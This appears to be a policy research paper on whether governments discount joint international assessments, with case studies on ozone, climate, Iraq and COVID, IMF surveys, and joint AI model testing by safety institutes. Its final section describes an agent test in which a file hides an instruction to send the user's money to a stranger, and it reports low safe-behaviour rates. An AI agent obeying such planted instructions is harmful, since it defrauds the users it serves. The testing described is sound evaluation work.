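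The general US withdrawal from international commitments is the most serious confounder. If the United States was refusing all such commitments, its refusal to back the Safety Report is very weak evidence of how it views AI assessments in particular. But the withdrawal was selective. The same administration kept CAISI in the Network, ran a joint test with Britain, expanded Pax Silica and, in June 2026, signed a joint statement on AI opportunities with 34 other countries. It avoided bodies with wide membership and some claim to speak for the world, and it took part in arrangements that it led or could easily leave.

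That pattern fits a concern over authority well. But the same concern may have driven the wider withdrawal, so the two explanations may be one, and the AI record alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The change of administration doesn't settle the matter either, because it is a single event and the Biden and Trump administrations also disagreed about how dangerous AI is and how much the government should regulate it. Any of these differences could have decided whether the Commerce Department's name appeared on the report.

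None of this shows how much states discount joint assessments, because an administration could refuse to sign anything while its analysts took each joint report as seriously as a memo from CAISI. The UN Panel will provide another useful comparison in 2029. Its first members' terms end on 11 February, about three weeks after the next American president takes office, so the new administration will have to decide early whether to support their successors.

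## Four cases from climate, ozone, weapons and disease

Few AI warnings are old enough to be checked. Earlier disputes over science and weapons make better tests because later events or investigations have settled most of them. In each of the four cases below, the United States had both a joint international assessment and its own national assessment of much the same question.

### Ozone: a joint assessment under American leadership

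In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting into the stratosphere. Radiation there would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause cancer, so the hypothesis threatened a large industry.

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Department of the Environment each published an assessment of ozone depletion. A member of parliament asked whether British advisers should reconsider theirs in light of the American one. The minister replied that both reports used similar evidence and largely agreed on how much ozone might be lost, but differed in how much confidence to place in the estimates (Hansard, 1979). A UN committee considered the two reports together in Paris that November, according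 to UNEP's *Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impacts* (1979).

National interests can enter an assessment most easily through its judgments of confidence. Britain was home to a major CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The US Congress, by contrast, had decided in 1977 that regulators could act without proof on any substance they might reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the chief American negotiator, Benedick (2005), recalled that the European Community relied largely on the data and arguments of a few chemical companies, and that his team once came across an official Community instruction on a French company's letterhead. Benedick was describing his opponents, so he may have chosen the least flattering examples.

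In 1984 two American agencies, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), began a much larger review with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme, the German research ministry and the European Commission. About 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year under American leadership. They produced *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, three volumes with nearly 1,100 pages of text. WMO credits its series of assessments as the basis for the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The three volumes came out in 1986, so they can have contributed only to the Protocol. Governments agreed in the Protocol to cut CFC production, and the US Senate ratified it unanimously.

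American leadership of the science surely made the joint finding easier for Washington to accept, because officials had little reason to suspect foreign bias in a study that their own agencies had organised. NASA also had an interest in the subject. NASA (2023), a history of the agency's ozone work, describes ozone monitoring as where the agency first made its mark in environmental research. But some members of the Reagan administration were not persuaded, even though they had the same American-led assessment as everyone else. Late in the negotiations, they tried to reverse the US position, belittling the science and suggesting that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses, and Reagan had to settle the matter himself.

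Industry's attitude probably mattered at least as much. A coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before formal negotiations began. It also stayed out of the campaign to weaken the treaty. With its main domestic opponents gone, the administration could act on the science with little political risk.

The European record supports this reading. The European Commission had co-sponsored the 1985 assessment, but the European Community still led the opposition to strong controls. In March 1987 a British minister told parliament that his department took part in the UN's ozone committee but was also having a computer model built in Cambridge, which would let it "conduct its own independent assessments" (Hansard 1987). According to Benedick, the British government had stopped funding the Antarctic team that discovered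 the ozone hole, and American chemical manufacturers paid instead because they wanted the uncertainty resolved either way.

The scientists who had warned about CFCs were right, although their models underestimated how soon ozone would thin. When governments signed the Protocol, nobody had measured a meaningful loss of ozone outside Antarctica, and the models predicted no such loss worldwide for at least twenty years at existing emissions. Six months later, an international panel reported that ozone had thinned over the populated northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs were the cause. According to NOAA's chronology, governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, each time within about a year of a new joint assessment.

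The ozone case mostly fits the argument from access for the United States, since the government trusted a review built on its own scientists' data. The case can't show how the US government would have treated an equally good study led from Moscow or Paris. European resistance fits the argument from conflicting interests better, because the European Community helped produce the science but still rejected its implications.

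### Climate: a national academy checks a joint finding

In 1987 Benedick proposed a similar international body for climate science. Some officials who usually opposed environmental regulation liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups feared it for the same reason. The IPCC began work the following year.

In January 2001, delegations from 99 countries met in Shanghai and approved the summary of the IPCC's third scientific assessment. *Summary for Policymakers* (Albritton, Allen and colleagues, 2001) concluded that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, with "likely" defined as a 66 to 90 per cent chance. It projected a further rise of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

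President George W. Bush had taken office that week. On 13 March, in *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (Bush, 2001), he told four senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. He objected that the treaty exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. He also refused to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, citing an Energy Department study of electricity prices and, more briefly, the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge".

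The White House asked for a national check on the joint finding only after this. On 11 May it wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask where climate science was most and least certain, and whether the IPCC's summaries differed in substance from the full reports. The second question was in effect about slant, since governments approve the summaries and scientists write the reports. The Academy paid for the study itself and answered on 6 June.

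The eleven committee members broadly confirmed the IPCC's findings. In the National Research Council's *Climate Change Science* (2001), they wrote that recent changes were likely mostly due to human activities, though they could not rule out a significant natural contribution. They also addressed almost exactly the question one would use to test for discounting, and judged that a comparable group of only American scientists would have written much the same report, apart from some normal differences in tone and emphasis. They found the summary consistent with the full text but thought it gave too few caveats. Governments had changed the summary only with the consent of the scientists in charge of the chapters, and most of the changes had little effect.

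The Academy's check was quick and not wholly independent. To meet the deadline, the committee relied mainly on its members' own knowledge and left out detailed references. One member, Thomas Karl, and the committee's consultant, Daniel Albritton, had helped draft the IPCC summary. The committee also interviewed Albritton when it investigated whether governments had altered the science. But its members included Richard Lindzen, a well-known critic of alarming climate forecasts, so its agreement with the IPCC meant more than it would have from a panel of IPCC authors.

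Five days after the Academy replied, Bush gave a speech, *Remarks on Global Climate Change* (Bush, 2001), in which he cited the Academy repeatedly and never mentioned the IPCC. He said the Academy had attributed the increase in greenhouse gases largely to human activity, but he left out its conclusion that humans had probably also caused most of the warming. He then listed what scientists didn't know and rejected Kyoto for the reasons he had given in March.

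In February 2002 he announced an alternative. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2002) set a voluntary target of cutting greenhouse gas intensity, the ratio of emissions to economic output, by 18 per cent in ten years. C2ES, a climate policy organisation, calculated that emissions themselves would still rise by 12 per cent. Both figures hold if the economy grows by about 37 per cent over the decade, because 0.82 × 1.37 is about 1.12.

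Bush's use of the Academy suggests that endorsement by a national body made the science easier to cite. It did not make him more willing to act. If his government had rejected Kyoto only because it doubted the IPCC, it should have reconsidered once its own academy had vouched for the report. The case is therefore good evidence for the version of the argument from interests in which a reader avoids a conclusion because accepting it would be against the reader's interests. Bush objected that Kyoto did not cover China, and no finding about the atmosphere could have changed that.

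Later research strengthened the 2001 findings. In September 2025 the National Academies (2025) called the evidence that greenhouse gases harm Americans beyond scientific dispute. The Environmental Protection Agency nevertheless repealed its own finding of danger on 12 February 2026, the same day that the United States voted against the members of the UN's AI panel. The agency argued that the law gave it no authority to act on global climate change, Pillion (2026) reported in *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal*. It dropped from the final rule a friendlier national assessment by an Energy Department group, which had argued that others overstated the danger. The administration had also announced in January that it would leave the IPCC, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International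 Organizations* (2026). The administration set aside the Academies as well, so the IPCC's foreign authors alone can hardly explain why it set aside the IPCC.

### Iraq: inspectors with better access than the spies

After UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, American intelligence agencies had to judge the country's weapons programmes largely from outside for nearly four years. In September 2002, during the debate about going to war, members of Congress asked for a formal estimate, which the agencies finished within weeks. They had not written a comprehensive assessment since December 2000, according to a Senate intelligence committee chapter, *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*.

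In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was expanding some of its programmes. They thought it had probably stocked between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents. Most of them also believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb by 2007 to 2009 if it had to make the fissile material itself. But they admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes, and they took Iraq's past success at hiding weapons as a reason to think there were some they hadn't detected.

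Some of the government's experts disagreed. The nuclear case depended heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department, which has the government's main expertise on centrifuges, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. It also called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The public version of the estimate left out much of this disagreement. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* highlights the words that American officials omitted from the public version.

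Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, handled nuclear questions, while a UN commission under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that three months of inspections had turned up no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. His staff had found no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets. With the help of outside experts, they had also concluded that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. The United States had handed over those documents only in February.

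Blix was more cautious. His inspectors had found no stockpiles, but Iraq had not accounted for some weapons it once held. He said that resolving the main remaining questions would take months. In February he had warned the Council that missing records did not prove the weapons still existed. His team found that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, as the American agencies had said, and Iraq began destroying those missiles under supervision.

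On 16 March, four days before the invasion began, Vice President Dick Cheney said in a television interview that ElBaradei was wrong. He argued that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Iraq was doing.

The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led search team with British and Australian members, later had free access to sites, documents and captured officials. Its final report, published in autumn 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and had abandoned its biological weapons programme in the mid-1990s. The team thought Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended, but it found only a small number of old chemical munitions. ElBaradei had been right, as had Blix in treating the missing weapons as an open question.

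The argument from access would have favoured the inspectors here. They could enter the factories, measure the tubes and interview Iraqi engineers, while most of the American agencies' evidence was indirect. Cheney had a basis for citing the IAEA's record, because its inspectors had missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. But at that time they visited mainly the sites that Iraq declared, and in 2003 they could go almost anywhere. Discounting the 2003 inspections because the same agency had failed before ignores this change in method.

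Of the examples in these cases, the tubes come closest to a single finding reached by both a national and an international body. Energy Department experts reached it in 2002 and the IAEA in 2003. The IAEA's version was stronger because it had also examined Iraqi records and workshops. The administration rejected both versions. If joint authorship had been the main obstacle, the Energy Department's dissent should have had more effect. Leaders who had already committed to a policy based on the threat had a reason to disbelieve anyone who denied it, which supports the argument from conflicting interests.

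### COVID-19: a joint study under the control of the state it investigated

In May 2020, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the organization to identify the source of the virus behind COVID-19. WHO cannot enter a country without permission, so it negotiated terms with China. The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international experts. The international experts spent four weeks in China from 14 January 2021, two of them in quarantine, and built largely on work Chinese scientists had already done.

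In its report, published on 30 March, the team considered it "likely to very likely" that the virus had passed from an animal to people through an intermediate host, and "extremely unlikely" that it had escaped from a laboratory. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, distanced himself from the second judgement the same day. He said that the team had not examined the laboratory question thoroughly enough and that its members had described difficulties in getting raw data. Members had asked for anonymised individual records of the 174 cases then known from December 2019, but received mostly summaries.

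Fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Norway, objected the same day that the study had started late and lacked access to complete, original data and samples. China also influenced the wording. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international members, later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had wanted to leave out the laboratory hypothesis, and that they agreed to include it on condition that the report recommended no specific studies to pursue it. In the cheap-talk example, two holdouts were enough to make a panel's text uninformative, and here the state under investigation supplied half of the team and nearly all of the data.

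President Joe Biden ordered the American intelligence agencies in May to report on the question within 90 days. In the summary they published in August, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural infection from an animal, all with low confidence. One, later identified as the FBI, favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three could not decide. The agencies said that to reach a firmer conclusion they would probably need more information from China, such as clinical samples and data on the earliest cases, which were much the same records that the joint team had lacked.

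By early 2023 the Energy Department had changed its assessment to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence, and the CIA did the same in January 2025. Neither published the evidence behind its change. In April 2025 a White House web page presented a laboratory leak as the true origin, with far more certainty than the CIA had expressed. That month China's government published its own paper, which cited the joint study's judgement on laboratories with approval and urged investigators to look in the United States.

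WHO tried again with an international advisory group that did not share authorship with the Chinese government. The group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but that it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information the group requested. The question was still open when the United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, and any further joint study must now proceed without the most powerful government that objected to the first.

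Much of the American reaction to the 2021 study was an objection to missing data. A national report with the same gaps would have deserved the same complaint, so this was not a discount in the strict sense. Hostility to WHO's authority also explains the reaction poorly, since the Biden administration had just brought the United States back into the organisation. Within the argument from conflicting interests, the case supports the narrower claim that readers are right to distrust a joint finding when an interested state controls both the records and the text. It gives little support to the claim that national assessors know more, because the American agencies had secret sources and still could not agree.

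Calling the Wuhan study joint did not reassure third parties either. The team's members wanted different things, as Thompson's argument requires, but one side could stop the others from investigating the conclusion it disliked.

### What differs between the cases

The table sets out the main differences as they looked to the US government at the time.

| | Ozone, 1980s | Climate, 2001 | Iraq, 2002–2003 | COVID-19, 2021 |
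|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to raw data | Good, with American agencies holding much of it | Good, mostly published research | Better for the inspectors than for US agencies | Poor for everyone outside China |
| Rival's control over the process | Little | Some, through approval of the summary | Iraq could obstruct but not edit | Extensive |
| Cost of accepting the finding | Moderate, and industry agreed to controls | High, in the administration's view | It would undercut the case for war | Low in money, but it would largely clear Chinese laboratories |
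| Confirmation by a trusted national body | Yes | Yes, by the Academy | Partly, by dissenting agencies | No, because the agencies split |
| American response | Accepted it and led the treaty | Cited the Academy and rejected Kyoto | Rejected it and invaded | Rejected it and ordered a national review |

The United States had good data and national confirmation in both the ozone and climate cases, but it acted only on ozone. The clearest difference was the cost of acting. CFCs came from a few producers that could develop substitutes, while carbon dioxide came from most of the economy. Good evidence was not enough in the Iraq case either, since the inspectors' better access did not sway a government already committed to a policy.

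Confirmation by a national body may still change what officials believe. Suppose the official in the hospital example reads her own academy's review of the panel's work, and it cuts her doubt about slant from 15 points to 5. The panel's variance falls from 250 to 50, its weight rises from 29 to 67 per cent, and her combined estimate goes from about 19 to 30 per cent. The academy has produced no new data about hospitals, only a reason for her to use the panel's. The Academy's review of the IPCC could have had the same effect on officials who sincerely suspected the summary of slant, whatever the president then decided about Kyoto.

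None of the cases yields a value for the discount. If the national version of a finding doesn't change an official's view at all, the formula divides by zero. That may be roughly what happened with the aluminium tubes, where senior officials seem to have dismissed the finding from both sources. With climate, the public record shows what Bush cited and did, but not his private estimate of the risk.

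Four cases are also too few to separate the causes. Even if each of the four factors in the table could take only two values, there would be 16 possible combinations, and the cases cover only four. In none of them did a rival control the process while the data were good and accepting the finding meant giving up little. The United States made all the main decisions, so the cases provide little evidence about how China weighs a joint report it had no part in writing.

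The choice of cases also affects the conclusions. People remember disputes that ended badly, and seldom write about an official who quietly accepted a joint report on shipping safety or crop disease. The joint assessments held up well on ozone, climate and Iraq in 2003, but we can't estimate from these cases how often such assessments are right. Using Iraq in 1990 instead would lead to the opposite conclusion, because a government that trusted the IAEA's routine inspections at that time would have missed a real weapons programme.

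Of these cases, the IPCC in 2001 most resembles the UN's AI panel. The panel reviews mostly published research, no single rival controls it, and its warnings could support costly limits on an important American industry. If CAISI or the president's science advisers checked its findings and agreed with them, officials who worry that the panel is biased should take it more seriously. Those who object to the cost of regulation, or to the UN having a say in it, would have no more reason to act than Bush had.

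## Whether larger states listen less: IMF reviews and experiments with officials

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews the economies of nearly all countries, from the United States to small island states. This allows a broader comparison than a handful of disputes, because researchers can ask whether large states take less notice of the same institution. In these reviews, which the Fund calls surveillance, staff visit a member country, question the finance ministry and central bank, and write a report that the Fund's executive board discusses. Staff also publish reports on the world economy and global finance twice a year. Governments own the Fund jointly, and the largest economies have the most votes, so its reviews are joint assessments, though they cover budgets and banks rather than AI risks.

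### What governments wanted from the Fund

In November 2008 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office sent a questionnaire to 351 finance ministries and central banks in 187 economies. The office's *Survey Evidence* reports replies from 179 of them, covering 129 economies. Officials said what they had wanted from the Fund over the previous two years and how effective it had been.

*IMF Interactions with Member Countries* (2009), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, divided the economies into five groups: the G7, 23 other advanced economies, 19 large emerging economies (including China and India), 62 smaller emerging economies, and 76 mostly poorer countries that could borrow from the Fund at low interest. The table gives some of its results as percentages of those who answered.

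| | G7 | Other advanced | Large emerging | Other emerging | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found dealings with the Fund effective overall | 77 | 68 | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Wanted a clear, objective assessment of their economy | 85 | 86 | 95 | 95 | 98 |
| Found the Fund effective at providing one | 77 | 84 | 65 | 81 | 82 |
| Wanted help developing policy frameworks | 38 | 57 | 42 | 70 | 93 |
| Wanted help with international policy coordination | 46 | 73 | 68 | 63 | 72 |
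| Number of institutions that replied | 13 | 37 | 22 | 60 | 47 |

Power alone does not seem to lead states to discount joint assessments. The G7 rated the Fund about as highly overall as the low-income countries did, and most of them wanted its assessment of their economy. The large emerging economies were the least satisfied. The G7 stood out mainly in wanting little from the Fund beyond assessments of their economies and exchanges of views. Only 38 per cent wanted its help with policy frameworks, compared with 93 per cent of the low-income group.

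Policy coordination included studying spillovers, the effects of one country's policies on others. One staff member who worked on a G7 country told the evaluators that its officials cared only about spillovers from the rest of the world and had no interest in the effects of their own policies abroad. An AI power could similarly welcome a panel's warnings about foreign models but not its questions about domestic ones.

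The groups are small. The G7 sent 13 replies, so one institution's answer changes a percentage by about 8 points, and the gap between 77 and 80 per cent is too small to be meaningful. The 24-point gap in overall ratings between large and smaller emerging economies is about twice its standard error, but that calculation treats the replies as a random sample, which they weren't. The difference in demand for help with policy frameworks is much too large for a few replies to explain.

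The questions also measured officials' satisfaction with the reviews rather than whether they believed them. An official can find a review effective because it was polite, agreed with the government and required no action. Fund staff were far less satisfied with their influence on the G7. Of those working on these countries, 45 per cent called their dealings effective overall, compared with 77 per cent of the countries' officials.

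### Borrowing, expertise and distrust

Poorer countries may value the IMF because they need its money. Its programmes brought them loans and debt relief and encouraged other donors to give. One finance minister said this put the Fund's staff in a position of power. A borrower's high ratings are therefore weak evidence that it trusts the Fund's analysis.

The G7 and the other advanced economies offer a better comparison, since the Fund dealt with both mainly through reviews, not loans. Both groups were almost equally likely to want an assessment, but the G7 wanted less help with policy. G7 respondents also thought less of the Fund's work, with 52 per cent rating it good or excellent on average across ten aspects of quality, compared with 64 per cent in the other advanced economies.

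Better expertise at home could explain this. A third of G7 respondents said that Fund staff lacked relevant technical knowledge, including of financial markets, compared with only 8 per cent in the other advanced economies. But the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Interactions with Advanced Economies* leaves open whether large states found the Fund's work too weak to be useful or did not want outsiders involved in their policies, particularly outsiders who might ask them to change course for the benefit of other countries. The evaluators asked officials what they thought of the work but did not judge its quality in depth themselves, so the survey can't show whether large states reasonably preferred better evidence or gave the Fund's work less weight than it deserved.

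Conflicting interests better explain how the large emerging economies responded to the reviews. When asked whose interests the Fund's reviews served, 86 per cent of respondents from these countries named its largest shareholders and 68 per cent named their own country (they could name both). Many also remembered the conditions that the Fund had attached to past loans. China's annual review fell two years behind because of tension over a 2007 decision that led the Fund to pay more attention to exchange rates. At the time of the survey, the United States had not taken part in the Fund's separate programme for examining financial systems, and officials from several other countries complained about this.

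A second round of surveys had similar results. A 2013 evaluation by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which examined whether members saw the Fund as a trusted adviser, found that large emerging economies and governments in Asia and Latin America were the most sceptical, while large advanced economies were the most indifferent. Both attitudes would look like neglect to an outsider, but better evidence or fairer procedures might persuade a sceptic and still not interest an official who feels no need for the advice.

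The Fund's managers offered a more favorable interpretation, stressing in the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director* (2009) that most officials in almost all groups had rated the Fund very positively. But surveys may overstate officials' approval of the Fund. In 2013 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office noted that many of its almost 400 interviews with officials were more negative than the survey results seemed to suggest.

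### Softer reviews for powerful members

Comparing ratings across countries works best if the Fund treats all countries alike, and it may not have. In the 2009 survey, 58 per cent of staff working on the G7 said that wanting to preserve good relations had made their assessments too cautious, compared with about 50 per cent for every other group. This is only weak evidence of special treatment, because the gap is small and only 29 staff members replied about the G7.

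The financial crisis supplied stronger evidence. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007 and found few clear warnings. In February 2007, months before the American market for risky mortgages collapsed, an internal task force presented the Fund's latest review of the United States as a model for examining a financial sector.

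From 2001 the IMF regularly assessed which emerging economies were at risk of a crisis, but it didn't assess advanced economies. Some senior staff and board members suggested including them in 2003 and 2004. It is not entirely clear why the IMF left them out, though some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments they were at risk. In 2009 the IMF built a version for advanced economies. When staff tested it on data available in 2006, it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks. But they had designed it after the crisis, so this doesn't show that an earlier version would have identified the risk.

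The evaluators found no open American pressure to change the message, although some other large advanced economies pressed staff to soften criticism. More often, staff censored themselves. They expected their managers to side with the government in a dispute, and some believed that strong dissent could ruin a career. They were in awe of the central banks, which had better data and large teams of skilled economists. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *How Did Country Authorities View the IMF's Performance?* reports that many officials thought the Fund criticised emerging and smaller advanced economies much more harshly than it criticised its largest shareholders.

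Because the Fund's reviews of the G7 were softer, the G7 ratings probably overstate how receptive these governments would be to unwelcome findings. The governments also had less to discount, since the Fund mostly repeated their own views, which in this case were wrong. The Fund usually received the data it requested from advanced economies but misread or ignored much of it, so access was not the main problem. An AI panel that deferred to CAISI because CAISI had tested the unreleased models could likewise repeat CAISI's errors.

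### What experiments show about sources

Unlike the surveys, experiments can change one feature of a piece of evidence while keeping the rest the same. In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between options whose features the researchers vary at random. Their choices show how much of one feature they would give up for another.

Vivalt, Coville and Kc, in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, used this method to compare local advice with formal studies. Their sample was 156 government officials, development bank staff and others at five workshops, according to a World Bank presentation. Participants chose between programmes with different estimated effects on enrolment rates. If β_L is the appeal that a local expert's recommendation adds to a programme, and β_E the appeal of one extra percentage point of enrolment, the value of the recommendation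 in points is

v = β_L / β_E

which came to 5.0. Officials would therefore have been about equally happy with a programme that a local expert recommended and that raised enrolment by 10 points, and one without the recommendation that raised it by 15. They also preferred evidence from another region to a local evaluation only if it showed an effect 5.8 points larger.

This is a large preference for local sources, but it may be sensible. A scheme that raises school attendance in one country can fail in another, and a local expert may know why. Local knowledge matters less for much of the evidence on AI, because a model that can break into a test network in London can do the same in Washington. It still matters for questions such as how well American hospitals protect their computers.

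Other officials have cared less about where research came from. *How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued larger studies more but, on average, did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. In the second, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters help to collect taxes, which raised the share of municipalities using such letters by 10 percentage points. The letters are cheap and few people object to them, so the result is weak evidence of how officials would respond to findings that could lead to restrictions on a major industry.

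Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, found that American education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that participants changed their minds more after good news about a programme than after bad news, and paid little attention to how uncertain an estimate was. Officials therefore weight estimates by their precision less than they should. If they respond to AI assessments in the same way, a warning from any source may move them less than a reassurance does.

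### A direct test for AI

These experiments mainly varied where and how researchers had done a study, not which governments backed it. A direct test for AI would show each official the same finding under one of four labels. In Washington, these could be CAISI alone, CAISI with its British counterpart, a panel of American and Chinese scientists, and the UN Panel. Officials would estimate how likely the danger is before and after reading the finding. Researchers would then calculate the discount by comparing the average change in log odds under each label.

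The text would also have to keep the apparent quality the same. Half of the officials could receive a note explaining that the testers had full access to the model and that an independent team had repeated the tests. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026), an experiment on evidence about social programmes, asked participants how valid they thought the evidence was and how feasible the programme would be. Similar questions could help to explain the officials' choices here.

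The researchers should also ask officials whether their government ought to endorse the finding and how much it should spend in response. The researchers could vary whether the finding concerned an American or a Chinese model, and whether it was alarming or reassuring. The table shows what the main patterns in the results would suggest.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The discount disappears when officials read the note on methods | They were using the label as a clue to quality |
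| The discount survives the note and is largest when the finding suits a rival | They expect slant |
| Officials believe all versions equally but won't endorse the UN's | They object to the UN's authority |
| American officials discount the UN version and Chinese officials don't | National politics matters more than power |
| Both discount it, and officials in smaller states with strong institutes don't | Power matters more than expertise |
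| Brazilian officials believe the American-Chinese panel more than CAISI | Agreement between rivals reassures outsiders |

Finding enough officials would be difficult. Suppose the national version multiplies the odds by six on average, and individual changes in the log odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is a guess. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a discount of 0.61, as in the first example, researchers would need about 30 officials per label. For a discount of 0.2, they would need about 275 per label, or 1,100 in each country, and few governments have that many people working on AI risk. Researchers could reduce the number needed by showing each official several findings under different labels, or they could include staff from related fields such as cybersecurity.

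Experimenters would also need to avoid deceiving officials about who produced a real finding. They could run part of the test with the Kimi K3 study, since they could truthfully describe its results as CAISI's or as the joint work of CAISI and AISI. The UN and American-Chinese versions would have to be openly hypothetical, and people may be more open-minded about an imaginary panel than about a real one. Chinese and American officials might also give their government's line instead of their own view, even anonymously. That would affect their answers on endorsement most, and would probably affect their estimates of how far a model could get into a hospital network least.

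## Whether testing models together earns trust

Officials have less reason to discount a joint finding when their own staff can repeat the work behind it. Repeating a model evaluation is usually easier than redoing a review of several hundred papers, so officials may be less likely to discount findings from joint testing than those from joint reviews.

A joint evaluation starts with a question, such as whether a model can break into a company's network. The institutes agree on the tasks, the tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and what counts as success. They then test the model separately and compare scores. If the scores differ, they look for the reason, which may be a programming mistake, a difference in method or, in principle, an attempt to make the model look better or worse than it is.

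### Why institutes get different scores for the same model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a trial in October and November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. They knew both tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to study the process rather than the model.

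On the maths problems, the American team scored the model at 96.4 per cent, the British team at 94.8 and the Singaporean team at 89.9, although the Americans and Singaporeans had shown it the same eight worked examples. After exchanging code and reading the model's answers together, the teams traced the differences to how each program extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

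The reading test had no such mistake. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The other two teams used basic instructions. The model scored 77.5 in Singapore, where the team gave it four examples, and 73.3 in Britain, where it got none. The American score is a better measure of what the model can do with expert help, while the British score may be a better measure of how it performs for a casual user.

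The American team gave a margin of error of 0.3 points and the British 0.4, far too little to explain a gap of more than nine. If these margins reflect only the luck of sampling, the full uncertainty in one institute's score is closer to

s_total = √(s_sampling² + s_method²)

where s_method is the typical difference that choices of method make. The three reading scores have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, so s_total is about 4.7 as well, and adding more questions would hardly reduce it. Three scores are too few for a reliable estimate, and the teams had varied their instructions on purpose. But an official who put 0.3 into the formula for weighting two estimates would give the American score far too much weight.

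The trial also shows how easily someone could mistake a technical difference for bias. Singapore's 6.5-point gap disappeared once the teams had read each other's code. If a Chinese institute had scored an American model that much lower than CAISI did, many people in Washington would probably have suspected its motives.

### From maths problems to AI agents

Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, reported in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025). Members tested Mistral Large, a French model, and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Telugu, to see whether the models' safeguards held up on subjects such as privacy and crime. They also gave Mistral Large two sets of hacking tasks, one of them an internal French set, and translated some of the tasks into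 Japanese and Korean.

This time they agreed on the instructions for the hacking tasks before starting, so they didn't have to reconcile methods afterwards. Another AI model graded the answers about safeguards, and its results looked similar across most languages. But people who knew the languages checked its grading and found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An institute without Telugu speakers could have repeated the automated test exactly and got the same wrong result.

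The third exercise, in July 2025, was the Network's largest up to then and covered AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, a user made an innocent request, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Singapore ran the tests, and people at the participating institutes graded the results in languages they knew.

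The larger of the two agents behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases on average and the smaller in about 23 per cent. Two other models also graded the agents' behaviour. Depending on the model and the language, they disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, usually because they were more lenient. Some disagreements were about what the user intended. Even human graders could differ over whether, for example, an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

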